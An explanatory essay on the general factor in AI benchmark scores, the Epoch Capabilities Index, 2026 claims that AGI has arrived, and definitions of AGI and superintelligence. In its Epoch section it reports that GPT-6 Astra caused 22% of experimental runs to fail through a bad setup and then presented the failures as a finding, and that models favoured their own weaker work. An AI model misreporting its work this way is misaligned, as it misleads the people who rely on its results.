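In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed *g* to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have repeatedly found this pattern across many populations and sets of tests.

They usually report how much of the variation in scores one factor accounts for. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that they rank and space people identically, and 0 means that a score on one gives no help in predicting the other. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, and there are *k* tests, the best single total accounts for this share of the variation:

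(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If five tests are unrelated, the general factor, *g*, accounts for 20% of the variation in scores, because each test supplies a fifth of it, and this share rises to 60% if the tests correlate at 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for people as 40 to 60%. Different sets of tests also produce almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95, and *g* helps predict school results, job performance and health.

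None of this proves that *g* is a thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more words and then reads better. Both theories predict a common factor without any single cause. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the same criticism of factor analysis in general, which can show that a single cause is a possible explanation but can't rule out others.

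### One factor in AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a general factor across ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tracked the factor over time.

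| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

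The studies used somewhat different methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. All of them are above the usual range for people, but there are reasons to discount them. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any sample that covers several years will show high correlations, though Krakauer's adjustment for release dates still leaves 77%. Developers also train on much of the same text and aim at the same benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks may also measure the same thing. The team that found 75% took it partly as evidence of this, and built new tests of more basic abilities.

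Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening as developers build models that specialize in long reasoning. The fall from 92% to 64% fits this, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm the weakening. When he subtracted the common factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as specialization hidden under general ability. But most of that average comes from the subtraction itself. When five tests count about equally toward the total being subtracted, the remainders nearly cancel out, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

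The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions go together, as do those for school arithmetic and short programming problems. Models therefore seem to differ in kind as well as in overall strength, though they differ much less in kind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One dimension dominated the scores on 39 benchmarks. The largest remaining difference was between Anthropic's Claude models and the rest, mainly because the Claude models were better at long tasks with tools and worse at vision than expected from their overall strength. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide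 to its rank in programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because of these correlations, Epoch publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which resembles how examiners compare students who sat different exams. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark rises as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty and levels off near the top. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

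In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, according to Epoch's newsletter, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored about 137 in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the top score had since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. A week after Fable 5.2's result, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on the index but did much worse when Epoch graded both models on its own staff's work.

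A score of 174 has no meaning by itself, and Epoch publishes curves that convert it into expected results on each benchmark. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ. The step from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the designers' assumptions set the size of the steps. This objection doesn't affect rankings, which need only the order, but it does affect claims about speed. Progress of fourteen points a year is steady on Epoch's scale, but another scale that puts the models in the same order could show progress speeding up or slowing down.

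### Close rivals

Some results look almost like a ladder. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on translating 341 pieces of textbook mathematics into a form that a computer can check. All nine models solved the same 129 pieces, and no model solved any of another 59. In 30 of the 36 pairings, the model with the higher total solved at least 95% of the pieces the other solved. In the typical pair, the higher-scoring model missed only two pieces that the other solved.

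Other tests show more variety, especially between models of similar strength. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar software. The task scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at tasks such as perceiving color.

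A single scale therefore works well for models that are far apart but badly for close rivals. A company choosing between the two leading programming models would learn more by trying both on its own software than by comparing their total scores.

### Models compared with people

All these correlations compare models with one another, so they can't show where people belong on the scale. In this invented example, mathematics and vision are the only abilities that matter:

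| | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 80 | 30 |
| Model C | 100 | 40 |
| Person | 40 | 95 |

The two abilities correlate perfectly among the three models, so one factor accounts for all the variation. But every model is far worse at vision than the person. If the two abilities count equally, Model C beats the person by 70 to 67.5. If vision counts for 60%, the person wins by 73 to 64. A common factor among models lets people rank the models against each other, but it doesn't show that their profiles resemble a person's or whether they are above or below human level.

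Real models have a similar weakness, though a smaller one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group started from a question that at least one of five models got wrong in the spring of 2026.

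The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 86%. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

Part of the drop is expected, because the scoring rule is stricter. A system that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People would get some of these questions wrong too. The exam also lowers the models' scores by leaving out easy questions that none of the five ever missed, just as a test made from optical illusions would lower people's scores. But the scoring rule doesn't explain why the errors are concentrated in vision, and that concentration should worry anyone who relies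 on a model to read instruments or check photographs.

### Ranking a jagged system

Defenders of a single scale reply that uneven abilities don't prevent a ranking if one side is better at nearly everything. Suppose Model D scored 100 in mathematics and 96 in vision. It would beat the person in the example under any weighting of the two scores.

A system that beat people at virtually everything would rank above them on every reasonable scale, even if it lost at a few tasks. If a machine leads people by 30 points on every task except one, where it trails by 60, people come out ahead only if that one task counts for more than a third of the total. A critic who insisted on such a weight would have to justify it. This is the best answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, and it means that superintelligence makes sense as a category even if "human level" doesn't.

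The reply is incomplete because "nearly everywhere" depends on how we divide up the tasks. A weakness in vision counts as one defeat if we treat vision as a single ability, but it could count as up to 21 if we divide vision into 21 abilities, as *HumanSightBench* does. The reply holds only if defeats stay rare under any sensible division.

By that test, anyone can rank Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-4, since it would be hard to find a task on which the older model does better. Whether it ranks above an ordinary adult depends on which abilities count most. The model comes out far ahead if those are mathematics and programming, but the adult comes out ahead if enough weight goes to seeing reliably, handling objects and remembering what happened last month.

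## Has AGI been reached?

Since at least 2023, people have been declaring that AGI exists. In October of that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They admitted that the language models of the time had many flaws, but expected later generations to see them as the first true examples of AGI, much as people now see ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. By 2026, some leaders of large companies were also saying that AGI had arrived.

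### Who has said yes

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026 that AGI had been reached. Fridman had suggested that an AI would count as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Geo News, 2026). According to R&D World, he had in mind an agent that creates a viral app, which is briefly worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Few people would call a company that collapses within months successful, so Huang's example doesn't meet even Fridman's test.

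Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that spring that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also said that people might later date the creation of AGI to this model, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

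On September 6, Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the city "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't use the term "AGI".

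Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but he gave no definition this time, so nobody can check it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Other people have given more qualified answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" but also that it was "sort of" here. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, defines AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He gave Claude Fable 5.2 some hard assignments, including starting a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered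 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. His answer was "almost", because Fable still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### Judging machines as we judge people

The fullest argument for yes appeared in *Nature* in early February 2026. Its authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes the main passages, and several philosophers replied underneath. The argument has five steps:

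1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.
2. We judge that other people are intelligent from their behavior, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
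3. It would be unfair to demand more of machines than of people.
4. Current language models hold conversations as well as people do and perform some tasks as well as experts. This is more evidence than we normally require before crediting a person with general intelligence.
5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues think most objections break the rule in step 3. Critics say language models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. Critics also say the models act only when asked, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

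The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging machines by their answers in the same way we judge people. When a person gives a sensible answer, part of our evidence of their intelligence is that we know the answer came from a human brain much like our own. Maudlin compares this to recognizing fruit in a grocery store. A quick look is normally enough, but if many people had spent years making objects that only look like fruit, a shopper would be sensible to inspect the fruit more closely. Maudlin thinks it is equally sensible to treat a machine's answers with more caution.

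This is a strong objection to step 4. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so a short conversation with a stranger is good evidence of thousands of abilities that nobody has tested. The same conversation with a jagged model is much weaker evidence. The models have passed far more tests than any person, but step 1 covers almost all cognitive tasks, including the untested ones. Researchers can answer this objection by testing the models on more kinds of tasks.

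Maudlin also makes the stronger claim that no performance could prove a machine intelligent, because a lookup table like Block's could give the same answers. The philosopher Edward Feser similarly objects that behavior can't distinguish real intelligence from a simulation of it. Maudlin considers the table's impossible size irrelevant, citing language models as unintelligent systems that give good answers without being larger than the universe. But whether language models are unintelligent is the point in dispute. If Maudlin and Feser are right, "intelligence" means something that no benchmark can detect, and step 1 must be dropped. They would still have no reason to expect a perfect simulation to do any task worse.

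Daniel Story found an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues use their definition. They define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human thinking involves controlling a body, they reply that requiring this ability is human-centered, since people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but it wouldn't have AGI under their definition if it lacked an important human ability. Chen and colleagues could fix this by excluding tasks that involve movement, as Morris and colleagues do, but they would then need a reason for excluding only those tasks.

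Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to reach them. He finds the comparison with an oracle hasty because critics dispute whether an oracle could be *generally* intelligent.

Children learn words from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues reply to this objection that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays just as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi objects that a gap this large suggests children and models learn in different ways. The chess comparison is right about skill, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as efficient learning. More data about children or chess masters can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to define intelligence.

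### The older tests

On September 10, 2026, the AGI Society, an organization of researchers, compared the evidence on GPT-6 Astra with tests proposed long before its release. The table covers several of these tests, along with ARC-AGI-3, and adds other published results.

| Test | What the machine must do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | Results from earlier GPT models |
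| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Near-perfect with OpenAI's memory features |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Not met, judging by trials of paid work |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | No known trial |
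| Robot Student Test | Enroll in a university and earn a degree as people do | No known trial |
| Piaget–MacGyver Room | Solve any problem that the objects in a room allow | No known trial |

The two tests that rely on results from earlier models are the easiest for a modern language model to pass. The Lovelace Test dates from 2001, when programmers could usually trace a program's output to rules they had written. Nobody can do that for most of what a language model writes, so passing the test no longer shows much.

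Most of the tests with no known trial require a robot, and AI may soon control robots well enough to attempt them. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 used robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and that it could do some tasks it had never trained on. It also beat most systems built to control robots on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is harder, because the robot has to find the coffee first.

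The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped check it. The proof shows what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra itself is generally intelligent.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

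Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had written with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The list comes from a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The right-hand column below is a rough estimate of who can do each task now.

| Task | People who can do it |
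|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Most adults |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Most adults who read novels |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Many adults |
| Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts | Careful writers |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Competent lawyers |
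| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Very few programmers |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | A few specialists, slowly |
| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | A tiny number of writers |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | A tiny number of writers |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | A tiny number of scientists |

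*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete. The list is too hard for that standard, because most well-educated adults would fail at least half of the tasks. To qualify, a system can fail only two, so it must complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks. Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

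The list works better as a bet. It names concrete achievements, and it includes both tasks that AI companies train for and tasks they probably don't, such as laughing at the right moment. But failing it would not show that a system is below human level. Judging the prize-level tasks also takes taste, so the two sides could still disagree about the result.

### Real work at Epoch

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own employees' work. In an earlier experiment, an employee, Anson Ho, tried to automate his work, and the AI failed every task. A larger version gave models regular Epoch tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

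Epoch graded each result by hand against a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the AI. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, for example, Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup, since a wrong conclusion can be worse than no experiment. Fable 5.1 had many examples to copy when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it put so much into the chart that readers would have struggled to understand it.

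Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

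A model can have a high average score without producing any acceptable results, because a result is acceptable only when nearly everything in it is right. A model that meets each of ten requirements 82% of the time will meet all ten only 14% of the time if its errors are independent.

Epoch's result is also limited evidence about AGI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so "not on any task" applies only to the tasks that were still too hard. Epoch's employees are specialists, and their standard may be much higher than a typical office's. Model rankings also depend on the test. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a different benchmark of professional work that gives partial credit.

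Another test, the Remote Labor Index, uses 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best result when the benchmark first appeared was 2.5%, according to The Decoder. The score has risen quickly, but 15.8% is still far from "most" work, and the projects include no physical jobs.

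### Applying the definitions

The table applies the main definitions of AGI and related standards to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Where nobody has tested these two models, it uses results from their recent predecessors.

| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Met | GPT-4.5, a much older model, passed a version in 2025 |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Met | It needs breadth and an unskilled person's ability, and ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
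| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | Unclear | It doesn't specify which humans or which tasks |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | Nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, and a strict reader could say no because of errors in vision |
| ARC Prize's definition | Untested | The models learn new games efficiently, but the definition covers every skill people can learn |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57%, and newer models have no published scores |
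| DeepMind's ten faculties | Untested | Good tests don't yet exist for all ten |
| Legg–Hutter measure | Untested | Nobody can calculate the score or knows where humans fall |
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Depends on *t* | Probably met for tasks of a few minutes, but not for tasks of a month |
| Schneider's strict AGI | Not met | The models know more than any person and make mistakes that no person would |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not met | The models fall short on most paid work, even on a computer |
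| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Not met | A machine would have to do most professions as well as a typical person |
| HLMI (Grace) | Not met | A single task that people do better or more cheaply is enough to fail |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Not met | The models still need supervision on ordinary research |
| TED-AI | Not met | The best experts still do better at choosing and judging research |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Not met | The economy has not changed on the scale of the industrial revolution |
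| Searle's strong AI | Untestable | Performance can't show whether a machine understands |

The definitions that these models meet mainly require breadth. The models fairly clearly don't meet definitions that depend on doing people's work, and it is mostly unknown whether they meet those that list mental abilities, because nobody has run the tests. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, applied four of the leading definitions to the models of early 2026 and concluded that they met none. Some of his reasons are out of date. He wrote that AI still often failed at simple web navigation, but OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Some of the changes since then move a verdict from "no" to "untested".

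OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that Astra made more progress on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra can fill in forms, update records and install software once somebody gives it a goal. But current models don't outperform people at most economically valuable work, even if only work done on computers is counted.

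Bond markets give some indirect evidence about whether transformative AI has arrived. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that each extra point of economic growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to bring 10% annual growth, real rates should be near 10%, but they are far lower. Investors could be wrong, as they have been about other technologies. But Karnofsky's definition concerns whether the change has happened, and a transformation that investors didn't expect would still show up in growth figures once it began.

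### Disagreements about facts and about words

These disagreements can be sorted by whether they would remain if both sides saw the same test results. The AI researcher Toby Walsh and Brockman, for example, could agree on every mistake Astra makes and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that Astra is AGI. But Brockman had said in the spring that AGI was "still going to be jagged", with basic gaps of this kind in the current technology.

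Brockman also made a factual prediction that AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. So far, Epoch's trials and the Remote Labor Index count against this prediction, if "able to do" means producing work that an employer would accept. Anyone who considers these trials unfair could test the prediction with better ones.

Other open questions of fact include whether a model can remember what it learned over several weeks, whether it can learn to drive with no more practice than a person, and how often it matches the median lawyer or accountant on a full day's work. Some questions are instead about how to use the word, such as whether an AGI needs a body, whether learning slowly makes a system less intelligent, and whether to compare it with ordinary adults or experts. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised the last of these about OpenAI's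 phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking "Which humans?"

Todd thinks the choice of words still matters. People have treated AGI as the point when AI could add to the labor force and do its own research, with enormous effects on the economy and on safety. If they hear that AGI is already here but see that life has hardly changed, they may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. That is a good reason to reserve the term for something more capable than today's models, though developers and critics can then keep moving the threshold, as people did with chess.

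Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving there from New York doesn't need to know exactly where it begins until they get close, because the route is mostly the same however the region is defined. No machine in 2015 was an AGI by either the Charter's definition or Hendrycks's ten abilities. In 2026 the answer depends on the definition, a sign that AI has come close to meeting at least some of them.

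The Bay Area comparison is less helpful for judging how far there is left to go, because the edges of AGI may be much further apart than the edges of the Bay Area. A system could match a well-educated adult on all ten of Hendrycks's abilities years before machines can do every job more cheaply than people. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) makes a similar point about chess. Nobody can name the day when computers began to play at a human level, but that day had passed by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

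## What superintelligence would be and how much room there is above humans

Most definitions of superintelligence require a machine to beat people at almost everything, but they differ over which people it must beat and by how much.

| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' top level | Every individual | Any lead |
| Bostrom | Humans (in his 1997 version, the best human brains) | A large lead |
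| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice their lead over the median professional |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years | Better results in about a tenth of the time |

No single engineer could design a modern airliner, so a machine slightly better than every individual engineer could reach Morris and colleagues' top level and still be worse than Boeing at designing one. Genewein and colleagues would require the machine to outperform Boeing too. If their hypothetical group had 30,000 experts working on one problem for ten years, it would put in 300,000 person-years, and the machine would have about a year to do better.

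The experts in this comparison have only the technology and books of 2010. Genewein and colleagues fixed a date because the standard would otherwise keep rising as better tools let people do more. People could also match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. The fixed date solves both problems but makes the test impossible to run, since 30,000 experts cannot forget everything invented since 2010.

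Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could no longer improve its results by helping. They thought this might set a much higher bar, because people with good AI tools may perform far above today's human level. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar comparison to question the idea of superintelligence, denying that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is a poor way to judge the tools themselves, because by the same reasoning no car is faster than a person driving one. The comparison does make sense for predicting who will have power, as long as people stay in control of their tools.

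### Faster, more numerous or smarter

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do more than 900 years of nonstop thinking in eight hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

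Speed probably can't make up for every difference between minds. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years, and presumably it wouldn't. Some people still doubt that quality is distinct from speed. Humans may be a special case because, with enough time and paper, they can carry out any procedure a computer can. The man in Searle's Chinese room can do that too, but the hard part is working out which procedure to follow, and a smarter mind might see in a minute what people wouldn't find in a million years. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most in the short run.

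### One event or two

The standard picture is that AGI arrives first and superintelligence later. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. Suppose a system scores 180 in mathematics and 60 in vision, where 100 is human level. If both scores rise by 20 points a year, vision reaches 100 after two years, when mathematics is at 220. If superintelligence requires 150 in both, the system needs another two and a half years. It would need only six months if vision rose by 100 points a year after reaching human level.

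The time between AGI and superintelligence therefore depends on how fast the weakest abilities improve once they reach human level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* uses Go to argue that this time will be short. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, passed every human player after three days. But Go favors this argument, because a program can practice by playing against itself millions of times. Chess programs took about thirty years to get from beating amateurs in tournaments to beating Kasparov.

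Copying could shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence. Anyone who has one AGI can run as many copies as their computers allow, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. If superintelligence is defined by comparison with groups of people, it could arrive at almost the same time as AGI.

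However, copies of one system share the same blind spots, so a million copies of a model that is bad at choosing experiments might just run more bad experiments. Human organizations do well partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical systems would get the same benefit.

### Four routes upward

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could add computing power and data, find new methods to replace today's, organize many AGIs into groups, or use AI to do the research that improves AI, as Good imagined. The routes don't exclude one another, and progress on one may speed up the others.

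Computing power is the easiest of these to forecast. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware rises about 2.5 times, and better algorithms do the same work with about a third of the computing. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about eleven a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Three years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase. They add that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails at almost every realistic problem, so these increases don't translate directly into intelligence.

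Self-improvement is the hardest to forecast, because AI could speed up research while research keeps getting harder. By one estimate, keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, a company whose computing grew tenfold a year could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. Without an increase in spending, reaching that number would take about two years. The AI systems would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

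### What digital minds can do that people can't

One reason to think there is a lot of room above human intelligence is hardware. MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A machine wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, because a brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel and uses far less energy. But engineers can add processors to a machine, while the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. MIRI also points out that people are bad at some skills that science needs, such as mental arithmetic, because evolution didn't select for them.

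Copying may matter more than speed. As Gubrud noted in 1997, copies of a machine don't have to be educated one by one. A company can also pause an AI system and restart it later on a better computer. If a thousand copies each learn from a different hospital, developers can combine what they learned and give all of it to every copy. Doctors have to share what they know by talking, writing and demonstrating, which loses much of the detail.

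These advantages grow as computers improve, so a machine that matched a person's abilities today would pull ahead in speed and numbers without becoming any smarter. It is less clear whether machines would also form better ideas. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people form deep, general concepts because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can read several books in seconds has less need to summarize the world, so it might never learn to do so as well as people do.

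### A 750-point lead

Chess shows what a large superhuman lead looks like in practice. The Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, converts a difference in ratings into an expected score per game:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400)),

where D is the player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Lead in points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
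| 400 | 0.91 |
| 750 | 0.987 |

Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 in 2014, and published lists have put the best chess programs a little above 3,600. The lists rate programs by their games against one another, so the comparison with people is rough, but it suggests a lead of about 750 points, the same gap that separates Carlsen from a good club player. In a hundred games against one of these programs, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 1.3 points, which amounts to two or three draws and no wins.

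Chess programs' lead over people can't keep growing forever. Most experts think a game between two perfect players would end in a draw, so neither could pull ahead of the other. In tic-tac-toe there is no room above people, since any attentive adult can already force a draw. How much room a superintelligence would have therefore depends on how close the best people already are to the best possible result in each task.

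### Limits on any mind

Some limits would apply to a superintelligence as much as to people. Pebblebed emphasizes computational hardness, because a proof that a problem is hard covers every possible method, including ones only a superintelligence could think of. Most experts believe that no efficient method exists for solving NP-complete problems, though this question, called P versus NP, is still open. If they are right, a superintelligence won't find one either.

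But that barrier is still only a conjecture, and in October 2026 AI disproved a related one that hundreds of studies had relied on, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. Under the hypothesis, the work needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of values to choose. After OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved it, The Standard interviewed Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it, for *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Impagliazzo said he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking.

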